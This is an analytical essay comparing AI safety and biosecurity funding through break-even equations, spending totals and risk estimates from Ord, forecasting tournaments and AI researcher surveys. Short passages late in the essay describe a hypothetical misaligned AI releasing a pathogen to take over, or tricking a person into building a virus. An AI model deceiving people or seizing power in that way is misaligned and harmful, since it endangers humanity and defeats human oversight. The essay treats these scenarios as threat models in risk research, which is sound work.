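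By default, the model counts only the next thousand years. If ten billion people were alive throughout, extinction would eliminate ten trillion years of life. Converting the model's results on that basis gives a rough estimate that the biosecurity portfolio removes 0.13 basis points of risk per billion dollars and the AI project 0.15. The true figures would differ, because the model also includes the benefits of preventing smaller catastrophes and allows for extinction later in the thousand years.

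The near-tie is interesting because the same method produced both numbers, but it is weak evidence. More than 99.6 per cent of the AI simulations showed no effect, so the average depends on the rare runs that did. Rethink Priorities found that when the model allows for a very long future, the expected value swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilises only after billions of simulations.

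The sample inputs were also placeholders. A developer at Rethink Priorities wrote in the comments on the launch post that users should take all the defaults lightly, because the team had focused on building a general tool. One reader found it odd that the AI megaproject was more likely to fail than a small AI project, and the developer agreed. Another reader noticed that a project to prevent a natural disaster scored about as well as the AI projects, even though the extinction risk from natural disasters is arguably tiny.

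In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. The organisation's *Methodology* names two inputs that remain uncertain: how total extinction risk divides among AI, biological and nuclear causes, and how far particular projects can reduce it. Small changes to the first input can move a large part of the budget. Rethink Priorities therefore says on its *Cross-Cause Fund* website that it is less confident in the split among funds for catastrophic risks than in its other recommendations.

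The newer model also takes 40 per cent off the value of non-AI work, including biosecurity and nuclear work, to allow for the ways AI could undo it. A staff member at Rethink Priorities said this figure came from personal judgement and from informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. The discount multiplies the advantage of AI safety by about 1.7, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

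The fund's allocation cannot be converted back into basis points, because it also reflects attitudes to risk, several moral views and diminishing returns. According to the same staff member, raising the discount to 90 per cent sends little extra money to AI safety and reduces the total for catastrophic risks.

### The estimates in one unit

| Estimate | Cause | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
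| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory method | Biological | 0.0000006 to 0.00003 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past attacks and wars | Biological | 0.00002 to 0.00006 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | Biological | 0.0002 to 0.008 |
| The same programme, with a 3% risk | Biological | 0.012 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 model, rough conversion | Biological | 0.13 |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 model, rough conversion | AI | 0.15 |
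| 80,000 Hours, with a 10% risk and 30 years of spending | AI | 3.3 |
| Rethink Priorities, five most plausible scenarios | Not specified | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Rethink Priorities, four "possible" scenarios | Not specified | 3.2 to 7.2 |
| Surveys of researchers, reported by Clatterbuck | Not specified | 0.1 to 10 |
| 0.01% Fund, if the project succeeds | Not specified | 1 to 10 |

The table has no row for nuclear war or climate change. Denkenberger and colleagues' resilient foods model comes closest to providing one for nuclear war, but it covers only one way of preparing.

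The unspecified figures should not be used to fill the gap, because a basis point is much harder to remove when the risk is small. If p is 10 per cent, or 1,000 basis points, removing one basis point means removing a thousandth of the AI risk. If biological risk is 3 per cent over the century, it means removing a three-hundredth of that risk. Ord estimates the risks from nuclear war and climate change at only 10 basis points each per century, so removing one basis point from either means removing a tenth of it.

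The requirement is even stricter if only the years before the AI transition count. If the transition is ten years away and the risk is spread evenly over the century, one basis point is a thirtieth of the biological risk in that period and all of the nuclear risk. A billion dollars cannot plausibly remove all of the nuclear risk. However, the resilient foods model includes higher nuclear estimates. At 0.25 per cent a year, the ten-year nuclear risk is about 250 basis points, so one basis point is again a small share.

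### Mistakes in reading the figures

According to *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mistaking a relative cut in risk for an absolute one overstates the benefit by a factor of 1/r, where r is the starting risk. The overstatement is tenfold for a 10 per cent AI risk and a thousandfold for a 0.1 per cent nuclear risk, so the mistake makes nuclear work look a hundred times better relative to AI safety than it is.

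The risk a project removes also depends on how long its effect lasts. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects to calculations that use the total risk over a long span instead of the risk in each period. Suppose a biosecurity grant cuts the risk by 1 per cent for only a year. If a 3 per cent risk is spread evenly over a century, the grant removes 0.03 basis points. Applying the same 1 per cent cut to the whole century would give 3 basis points. AI safety work is less exposed to this error because p applies to a single event, but the work still has to influence the systems that exist when the transition comes.

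People's reasons for making an estimate also affect the number they choose. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities wrote in the discussion of the 2026 fund that he considered no effective altruist organisation, including his own, unbiased about dividing money among causes. Bias can also lower an estimate for the author's own field. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to persuade sceptics that extreme biological risks deserve more money even on pessimistic assumptions, so a low figure made their argument stronger. Using that figure as a best estimate for biosecurity, next to a more hopeful one for AI safety, gives AI safety an advantage that their paper does not support.

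## How does the money already being spent change the ranking?

The reduction ratio depends on tractability and existing spending. Estimates of tractability are mostly guesswork, but spending is better documented. According to spending records, grantmakers give several times as much to AI safety as to work on worst-case pandemics. By itself, this favours biosecurity, because an extra dollar achieves more in a smaller field. The size of this advantage depends on whether we also count spending on company safety teams and government biodefence.

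### Spending on AI safety

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its September 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

Totals for all grantmakers vary with the definition of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field, lists amounts that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Some of this money is counted twice, because funders give to one another. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a stricter definition and starts from $220 million for 2025.

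Governments spend less. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, allotted its AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year after that. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, received $10 million for 2026, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* puts the centre's budget at $11 million and the 2027 request at $28 million.

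The largest unknown is how much AI companies spend on safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of the company, writes that they invest substantial resources but gives no figure. Safety staff at the big companies can earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If the companies together employ a thousand such people at $2 million each, including computing, they spend $2 billion a year, more than all the grants. The headcount and the cost per person are assumptions, and the true total could easily be half or double.

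### Spending on pandemics

Coefficient Giving also funded biosecurity with $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total will be about $200 million. Its AI safety budget was 5.6 times its biosecurity budget in 2024 and 5.4 times in 2025, and it will be about five times in 2026. Both budgets have grown about sixfold in two years, so the ratio between them has barely changed.

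Other donors lean further towards AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity in 2025, a ratio of twelve to one (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*).

A single new project can noticeably change total biosecurity spending. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the full amount were spread over four years, it would come to about $100 million a year, half of what Coefficient Giving is on course to give to biosecurity in 2026. But the lab will also use AI to develop medicines, and its work on AI-enabled biological risk could count as either biosecurity or AI safety.

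Government spending on biodefence is much larger than any of this. For 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.6 billion for the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme and $0.7 billion for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against biological threats abroad. BARDA, a health agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, has about $1 billion. These three budgets alone total about $3.3 billion.

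### What should count

Money counts as effective spending only to the extent that it reduces the risk in question, and much biodefence money does little to reduce the risk of extinction. A 2021 congressional investigation found that America's emergency medical stockpile had spent nearly half its budget over the previous decade on an anthrax vaccine. An anthrax attack can kill many people, but the disease very rarely spreads from person to person, so it is unlikely to cause a pandemic, let alone one that ends humanity.

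Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions suggest a rough weight for the rest of this spending. They assume a 20 per cent cut in ordinary biological attacks and a 1 per cent cut in existential risk, which implies that ordinary health security does about a twentieth as much against existential risk. At that weight, $3.3 billion of government biodefence counts as about $165 million spent on existential risk.

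Company safety teams deserve a higher weight because some of their research on understanding and controlling models is the same work that grants pay for. Some of their other research mainly protects the company's products or reputation. A weight of one half is a guess, but zero and one both seem too extreme.

Some company spending probably shouldn't count toward AI safety at all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to providing tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services in the United States. That help may prevent serious attacks, but it does little to stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong goals.

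Pledges also overstate how much is being spent on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. OpenAI announced that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in those areas, jobs and community programmes. Zaremba reported that in June 2026 the foundation was finalising about $130 million in AI resilience grants. Only part of that counts as AI safety spending, because the programme covers pandemics, cybersecurity and young people as well as the safety of AI models.

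These choices can change S more than tenfold. In biosecurity, the total rises from about $200 million to $3.5 billion if government biodefence counts in full. In AI safety, the 2025 total is $157 million if only Coefficient Giving's spending on technical research counts, or about $2.7 billion if all other grants, government institutes and the assumed company spending are included.

### The break-even point under each count

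The table applies the break-even equation to AI safety and biosecurity, assuming equal tractability and ten years to the transition. A pre-transition risk of 0.3 per cent corresponds to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and 1 per cent comes from the earlier grid.

The narrow count uses only Coefficient Giving's grants. For AI safety, the broad count includes all the grants in Manifund's survey, government institutes and $2 billion of company spending. For biosecurity, it includes the three American budgets. The weighted count halves the company spending and counts only a twentieth of the biodefence spending.

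| Count | AI safety | Biosecurity | ρ | Break-even p, hT = 0.3% | Break-even p, hT = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | 5 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Broad | $4 billion | $3.5 billion | 1.1 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Weighted | $3 billion | $0.37 billion | 8 | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Narrow AI, broad biosecurity | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| Broad AI, narrow biosecurity | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | 20 | 5.7% | 17% |

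A person who puts p at 10 per cent should favour AI safety in every row, except in the last row if the biological risk is at the higher figure. The choice of count matters much more for someone who puts p at 2 per cent. With the lower biological risk, that person should favour AI safety under the narrow count but biosecurity under the weighted count.

The last two rows show the effect of counting one field narrowly and the other broadly. The break-even p differs about sixtyfold between them, although the risks and the work are the same. This mistake is easy to make because the available figures are of different kinds: there are good records of AI safety grants, large government budgets for biodefence and no reliable figures for companies.

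The broad count also undervalues biosecurity if tractability is held equal. One per cent of $3.5 billion is $35 million, which would raise the $200 million already going to work on the worst pandemics by about 17 per cent if it were all spent there. The broad budget would then have a much higher k than the narrow one, even though the next dollar would do exactly as much good as before. Equal tractability is most plausible when each cause's budget contains only relevant money, so the weighted count is the best of the three, even though its weights are rough.

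### How small would nuclear spending have to be?

Even the narrow count is difficult for nuclear risk. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but Manifund notes that Longview publishes figures only for its AI fund. Defence budgets contain far larger sums, but much of the money for nuclear forces maintains the weapons that create the danger. Spending on systems that prevent false alarms clearly belongs in the count, but whether to include spending on new missiles depends on how much someone trusts deterrence.

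The equation can instead give the largest budget at which nuclear work would still break even. Suppose p is 10 per cent, the transition is ten years away and AI safety has the weighted $3 billion. With equal tractability, the limit is about $2.7 million a year on Ord's estimate of the nuclear risk, and about $675 million on the higher of the two estimates from Denkenberger and colleagues. If effective spending is some tens of millions of dollars, nuclear work falls well short of break-even on Ord's estimate and well exceeds it on the other. More accurate spending figures would not settle whether nuclear work breaks even, because the risk estimates differ by far more than any likely error in the spending.

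### Does the next billion buy less?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expected total spending on existential risk to reach at least tens of billions of dollars over the next few decades, and perhaps hundreds of billions. He has argued that because a donation now adds to that larger total, donors should expect lower returns than the first billion dollars brought. He guessed that they would be 10 to 100 times lower.

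Todd compared existential risk with global health charities, such as those that distribute bed nets. A hundredfold fall in returns could easily reverse that comparison, but it doesn't affect the choice between AI safety and biosecurity if returns fall equally in both.

Todd's best guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic. Dividing by S already accounts for diminishing returns of that kind, so a further penalty for AI safety would count its size twice. But his argument suggests defining S differently. Research accumulates, so a field's total spending by the transition may matter more than its budget this year.

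One reply to Todd is that AI safety was so immature that there may have been no easy problems to spend the first money on. Later money would then do no less good, and it could do more if researchers now know what to work on.

Coefficient Giving's experience gives this some support. It reports in its letter that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable by early 2025, and that the field now mainly lacked money and talent rather than useful lines of research. Its technical AI safety grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In the September update, it was still finding opportunities it was excited about, including its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to start a new alignment research organisation.

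If the whole field had grown as fast as those technical grants, k would have had to rise by a factor of 3.4 for the next dollar to keep its value. The grants show that a funder found more proposals it liked, which is not evidence that k rose that much. The funder was also trying to recruit staff and attract other donors at the time. The same update describes more promising projects than people to run them in both AI safety and biosecurity, so it is not evidence that returns are falling more slowly in AI safety.

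### The money that may be coming

Much more money may arrive soon from people and foundations that own parts of AI companies. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that a shortage of people to choose the grants is holding most of it back. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, including about $2 million for two AI safety grants.

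PierreChuzeville models what might happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn their shares into cash. In the base case, yearly funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays level until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it well in 2028, and about $20 billion accumulates by 2032. The model is a scenario rather than a forecast, and nearly all the new money depends on two linked events.

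Its estimate of how much money the field can use already looks low. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026, although some of the grants pay out over several years.

The effect on the ranking depends on who receives the money. Suppose that $6.8 billion a year is added to the weighted count, with a pre-transition risk of 0.3 per cent:

| Share of the new money going to biosecurity | ρ | Break-even p |
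|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 7.4% |
| A tenth | 9 | 2.6% |
| A third | 3 | 0.8% |

If all the new money goes to AI safety, biosecurity becomes the better choice for anyone who puts p below about 7 per cent, roughly three times the present threshold. Giving biosecurity a tenth keeps the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity spending close to its present 8, because biosecurity already receives about a tenth of the combined total. If biosecurity receives a third of the new money, AI safety becomes the better choice even for many people who think AI catastrophe is unlikely.

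It is quite possible that a large share will go to biosecurity. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme includes pandemic defence, and the foundation appointed a head of bio-resilience in July 2026. The biosecurity field is also small enough for one donor to change the answer. An extra $1 billion a year there, with AI safety spending unchanged, would cut the break-even p from 2.4 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

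Unspent money doesn't enter S, because it isn't paying for any work yet, but another donation to the same funds may only add to what is waiting to be spent. A donor can avoid this problem by finding a good AI safety project that the large funders have missed, or by funding work that has to start now. New organisations take time to hire and grow, so money that arrives in 2028 can't make up for the two years lost.

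## How low must the chance of AI catastrophe be for biosecurity to come out ahead?

If AI safety and biosecurity are equally tractable, the weighted spending figures give a reduction ratio of about 8, meaning the next dollar removes eight times as large a share of biological risk as of AI risk. The break-even value of p then depends on the chance of a biological catastrophe before the AI transition. If that chance is 2 per cent, biosecurity is the better choice for anyone who puts p below about 14 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, p must be below 2.4 per cent, and at 0.012 per cent, it must be below 0.1 per cent. Published estimates can support any of these biological figures, and forecasters disagree about them even more than they disagree about AI.

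### Ord's estimates

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* (2020) are the usual starting point because one person estimated all the risks in the same way. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he meant these numbers to show only the right order of magnitude.

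On Ord's numbers, the ranking depends on whether pandemic risk after the transition to transformative AI counts. Over the whole century, the AI risk is three times the pandemic risk, and the break-even equation gives a ratio of 3.3. That is well below 8, so biosecurity would be the better choice. However, the equation counts biological risk only until the transition, and in July 2026 Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. If the pandemic risk is the same every year, it comes to about 0.4 per cent over the next 12 years. Biosecurity then needs a ratio of 27 to break even, which is well above 8, so AI safety would be the better choice.

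His 1 in 10 also accounts for the possibility that no such AI arrives this century. Since p is conditional on such AI arriving, his p would be somewhat higher.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book, but that pandemic and AI risk had moved in no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved far. Governments had spent disappointingly little on biodefence after Covid, and scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. For AI, he welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about the race between large companies. In a later podcast, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*,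 he still put the total risk this century at about one in six.

### The forecasting tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about extinction risks from AI and from biological threats. For AI, participants estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. They wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other before giving a final answer. The organisers asked about biological extinction in a separate survey without written reasons, because they did not want people to discuss how a pathogen could kill everyone. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported the biological results.

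| Group | AI extinction by 2100 (median) | Biological extinction by 2100 (median) | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on each risk | 3% | 1.01% | 3 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 |

The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk was lower than the experts' by a factor of eight, but their estimate of biological risk was lower by a factor of 84. Biosecurity's break-even ratio is therefore ten times higher on the superforecasters' numbers than on the experts'. A lower estimate of AI risk favours biosecurity only if it does not come with a proportionally larger drop in the estimate of biological risk.

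Neither row is strong evidence. The biological expert median comes from seven people, and Williams expects them to be more worried than typical biosecurity specialists, because the organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. The AI expert median comes from 29 people. Superforecasters have a good record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, but nobody has tested their forecasts over 80 years. All the forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

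The tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. According to the EA Forum post on the AI results, those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for the top fifth was 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI experts. These lower estimates may show better judgement, although the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

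These medians also combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with the chance that it ends in disaster. A follow-up survey measured something closer to p by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2200, and AI experts gave 7 per cent. With the same biological estimates, the break-even ratio rises from 32 to about 260 for superforecasters and from 3 to about 7.5 for experts. The follow-up did not specify the cause of extinction, so other risks may account for a small part of these figures.

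Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, so their allocation fits their extinction estimates better than their estimates of global catastrophe.

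### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. Its most recent survey was in December 2024, with results released in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

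The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among 1,321 respondents.

This question is closer to p than the tournament's, because it has no deadline and includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction. But it isn't limited to misaligned AI, so a respondent could include a pandemic that terrorists caused with AI's help, which belongs on the biological side of a comparison with biosecurity.

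The choice between the median and the mean can reverse the ranking. With a 2 per cent biological risk, biosecurity needs a ratio of 5.6 to break even if p is the median and 11 if p is the mean. The weighted ratio is 8, so biosecurity comes out ahead with the median but behind with the mean. Someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because the benefit of AI safety work is proportional to p. But a minority of high answers raises the mean, and someone who thinks those respondents have poor judgement could reasonably give them less weight.

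Estimates seem to depend much less on the wording of the question than on who answers it. In 2023, each respondent answered questions about outcomes like extinction in two different ways, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5 per cent on three of the four versions and 10 per cent on the other. At a public event at Harvard, an adapted version of the same question produced a mean of 50.5 per cent from an audience that had chosen to attend.

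It is less clear how much the researchers' answers should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Well-known individuals, who have often thought about the question for years, also disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, both AI researchers, and warns that people use different definitions. With a 2 per cent biological risk and a ratio of 8, the break-even point is 16 per cent, so Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20 per cent favours AI safety, while Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent extends to both sides of it.

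Some figures should not go into the equation because they include harms well short of existential catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years at 10 per cent, unless there are more safeguards. The number matches AI Impacts' median, but it covers any harm that causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Covid was much worse than that, and Ord says it was not an existential risk.

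### Cotra's case for biosecurity

The surveys of AI researchers estimate the risk from AI but not from biology. Ajeya Cotra, who was then working on AI at what is now Coefficient Giving, estimated both in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (Cotra, 2025). She put existential risk at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. She still thought that many generalists, people whose strengths are in areas such as operations, analysis and writing, should probably switch from AI safety to biosecurity.

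Her first reason was that biosecurity is much more neglected. Her second was that it has plenty of straightforward practical work that could remove a large part of the risk, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. In non-technical work, it can be difficult to tell whether a project matters, or even whether it does more good than harm.

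To find out what her conclusion requires, take the middle of each range, which gives 25 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for biology. The AI risk is 12.5 times as large. It might seem that biosecurity breaks even if the next unit of work removes 12.5 times as large a share of the risk, but the equation gives about 17:

0.25/0.75 ÷ 0.02 = 16.7

The difference arises because biosecurity work has lasting value only if humanity survives AI. With p at 25 per cent, it keeps three quarters of that value, and 12.5 divided by 0.75 is 16.7.

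| AI risk | Biological risk | Plain ratio | Break-even ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 6.7 | 8 |
| 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 17 |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 43 |

Neglectedness accounts for part of the factor of 17, because the spending ratio is 5 on the narrow count and 8 on the weighted one. Biosecurity would have to make up the rest by being two or three times as tractable as AI safety. With the estimates that most favour her conclusion, equal tractability is enough on the weighted count, but with the least favourable estimates biosecurity has to be more than five times as tractable.

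Biosecurity could plausibly be two or three times as tractable as AI safety work. If doubling the work removes 10 per cent of the biological risk, as the usual rule of thumb suggests, but only 3 per cent of the AI risk, as Denkenberger and colleagues assumed, biosecurity is about 3.5 times as tractable. Nobody has measured either figure, but we have reason to expect good returns from the kind of work Cotra describes. Ord points out that cleaner air and better detection work against a wide range of pathogens, including new ones, and require little effort from the public.

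Cotra's advice also concerns people's careers rather than money, so S in the equation should be the number of capable people already doing the work. The spending ratio is only a rough guide to that number. The case for switching also depends on who is switching, and she had people with particular backgrounds in mind.

The biological risk estimate is the weakest input. Cotra wrote that biology was not her field and that she was largely deferring to Snyder-Beattie, a colleague who works on biosecurity. She said he expects superintelligence about as soon as she does and that the figures take this into account. If the full 2 per cent risk falls within the next ten years, the yearly risk is about six times the average that Ord's 1 in 30 implies. This would be a steep increase, though her figure probably includes people using AI to make worse pathogens.

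### What the percentages leave out

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, replied that comparing percentages of existential risk leaves out much of what AI work can achieve. That work might make a good future better, prevent futures with enormous suffering, or stop a small group from using AI to seize power. He also suggested that people should generally work on whatever will do most to determine the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

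The objection affects the equation because the value of the future cancels out only if both kinds of work raise the chance of the same future. If AI work also improves that future, its benefit is larger than the fall in p. If the improvement is worth as much as the reduction in risk, the break-even ratio doubles from 17 to 33, and biosecurity would have to be about four times as tractable under the weighted count.

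Cotra accepted that anyone who finds these considerations persuasive, and is suited to the work, has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thought most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover or ordinary misuse, where the comparison with biosecurity is fair. Her reply seems right about those generalists, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to start a project on the neglected problems Lifland listed.

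### Is the biological estimate too high?

David Thorstad questioned the biological estimate. He said there was little evidence for existential risk from biology, that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what worried them, and that the answers he got were not very plausible. If he is right and the risk is 0.2 per cent rather than 2 per cent, biosecurity needs a ratio of 167 to match a 25 per cent AI risk, which is more than any plausible difference in spending or tractability could provide.

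Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. He would consider it an existential risk if humanity were unprepared. This addresses Thorstad's complaint that people will not name a concrete danger, but it does not show that the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology is as high as 1 to 3 per cent. That chance also depends on whether anyone builds such organisms and whether defences are ready.

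The tournament gives Thorstad some support. Many participants doubted that states or terrorists would want a weapon they cannot aim, and for most of the questions about biological weapons they found no past attack large enough to count. Williams also reports that the experts gave much higher estimates of overall risk than the superforecasters, but that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular dangers, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. Either the experts had other dangers in mind, or their overall estimates were inconsistent with their more specific ones.

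The absence of past cases is weak evidence that a new technology won't cause extinction, and AI has no past cases either. If someone dismisses biological extinction for this reason, the same argument may also lower their estimate of p, the chance of AI catastrophe.

### Defences against a hostile AI

Cotra's comparison also leaves out a benefit of biosecurity. Her figure for biological risk includes accidents and attacks by people who use AI, but not a misaligned AI releasing a pathogen to take over. She counts that as AI risk, even though protective equipment and early detection could help against it. She thought this biased her figures somewhat towards AI safety, but not hugely, because pathogens are only one way for an AI to take over.

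A small addition to the equation shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of AI catastrophes that strong biological defences would prevent, and suppose that biosecurity work cuts this share of AI risk by the same percentage as it cuts ordinary biological risk. The break-even ratio becomes:

ρ = p / ((1 − p) × hT + f × p)

At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, the break-even ratio falls from 17 to 12.5 if f is 2 per cent, to 9 if f is 5 per cent and to 6 if f is 10 per cent. Even a small share makes a large difference, because a tenth of a 25 per cent AI risk is more than her whole biological risk. If f is 10 per cent, the ratio never exceeds 10, however high p is, which gives people who are very worried about AI a reason to fund biosecurity.

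The value of f is hard to estimate. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a superintelligent system might trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that the plan would work, because making a virus takes many delicate steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. If he is right, f is low because few AI catastrophes would involve a pathogen. It would also be low if the AI were capable enough to get around the defences or use another weapon. Biological defences help most in between, when an AI can make a pathogen but could not defeat humanity without one.

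### The calculation for sceptics

People who doubt that AI is very dangerous can start from their own p and use the table to find the reduction ratio above which biosecurity comes out ahead. The table uses the middle of Cotra's biological range, ten years at the average rate that Ord's estimate implies, and the superforecasters' median.

| AI catastrophe probability (p) | Biological risk 2% | Biological risk 0.3% | Biological risk 0.012% |
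|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3.4 | 84 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 18 | 440 |

At a ratio of 8, all three sceptics should choose biosecurity if biological risk is 2 per cent. The one who puts p at 1 per cent should do so even if the next dollar removed twice as large a share of AI risk as of biological risk. If biological risk is 0.3 per cent, that person should still choose biosecurity at a ratio of 8, but the one who puts p at 5 per cent should choose AI safety unless biosecurity is more than twice as tractable. If biological risk is 0.012 per cent, biosecurity roughly breaks even for the person who puts p at 0.1 per cent and falls far short for the other two. Even this overstates the case for biosecurity, because the superforecasters' figure covers the whole period to 2100.

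The right column for a sceptic depends partly on why they doubt the AI risk. Some participants in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that millions of people live in very remote places. These are also good reasons to doubt that a pandemic would cause extinction, so a person who finds them convincing should lower both estimates. Others argued that AI systems would not have ill intent, or that people would not give them control of critical systems. Those are reasons to lower p but not the chance of an engineered pandemic, so a person who relies on them has a much better case for biosecurity.

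In *Critical review of The Precipice*, James Fodor argues that Ord's estimates are too high for both AI and engineered pandemics. The tournament post on the EA Forum lists Fodor's AI estimate as 0.0005 per cent by 2120. At a ratio of 8, biosecurity comes out ahead if the biological risk is above about 0.00006 per cent, and even the superforecasters' figure is 200 times that threshold.

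## Has AI raised biological risk enough to change the answer?

Ord published his estimate for engineered pandemics in 2020, and the tournament forecasts date from 2022. Since then, AI models have begun to outscore virologists on questions about laboratory work. If AI has multiplied the biological risk by five, the break-even value of p rises from 2.4 per cent to about 11 per cent using Ord's estimate, and many people who now favour AI safety should favour biosecurity instead. There is some evidence that AI has increased the risk, but it mostly concerns epidemics far smaller than an existential catastrophe, and the models of mid-2025 had little effect in the largest laboratory trial.

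### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
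| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

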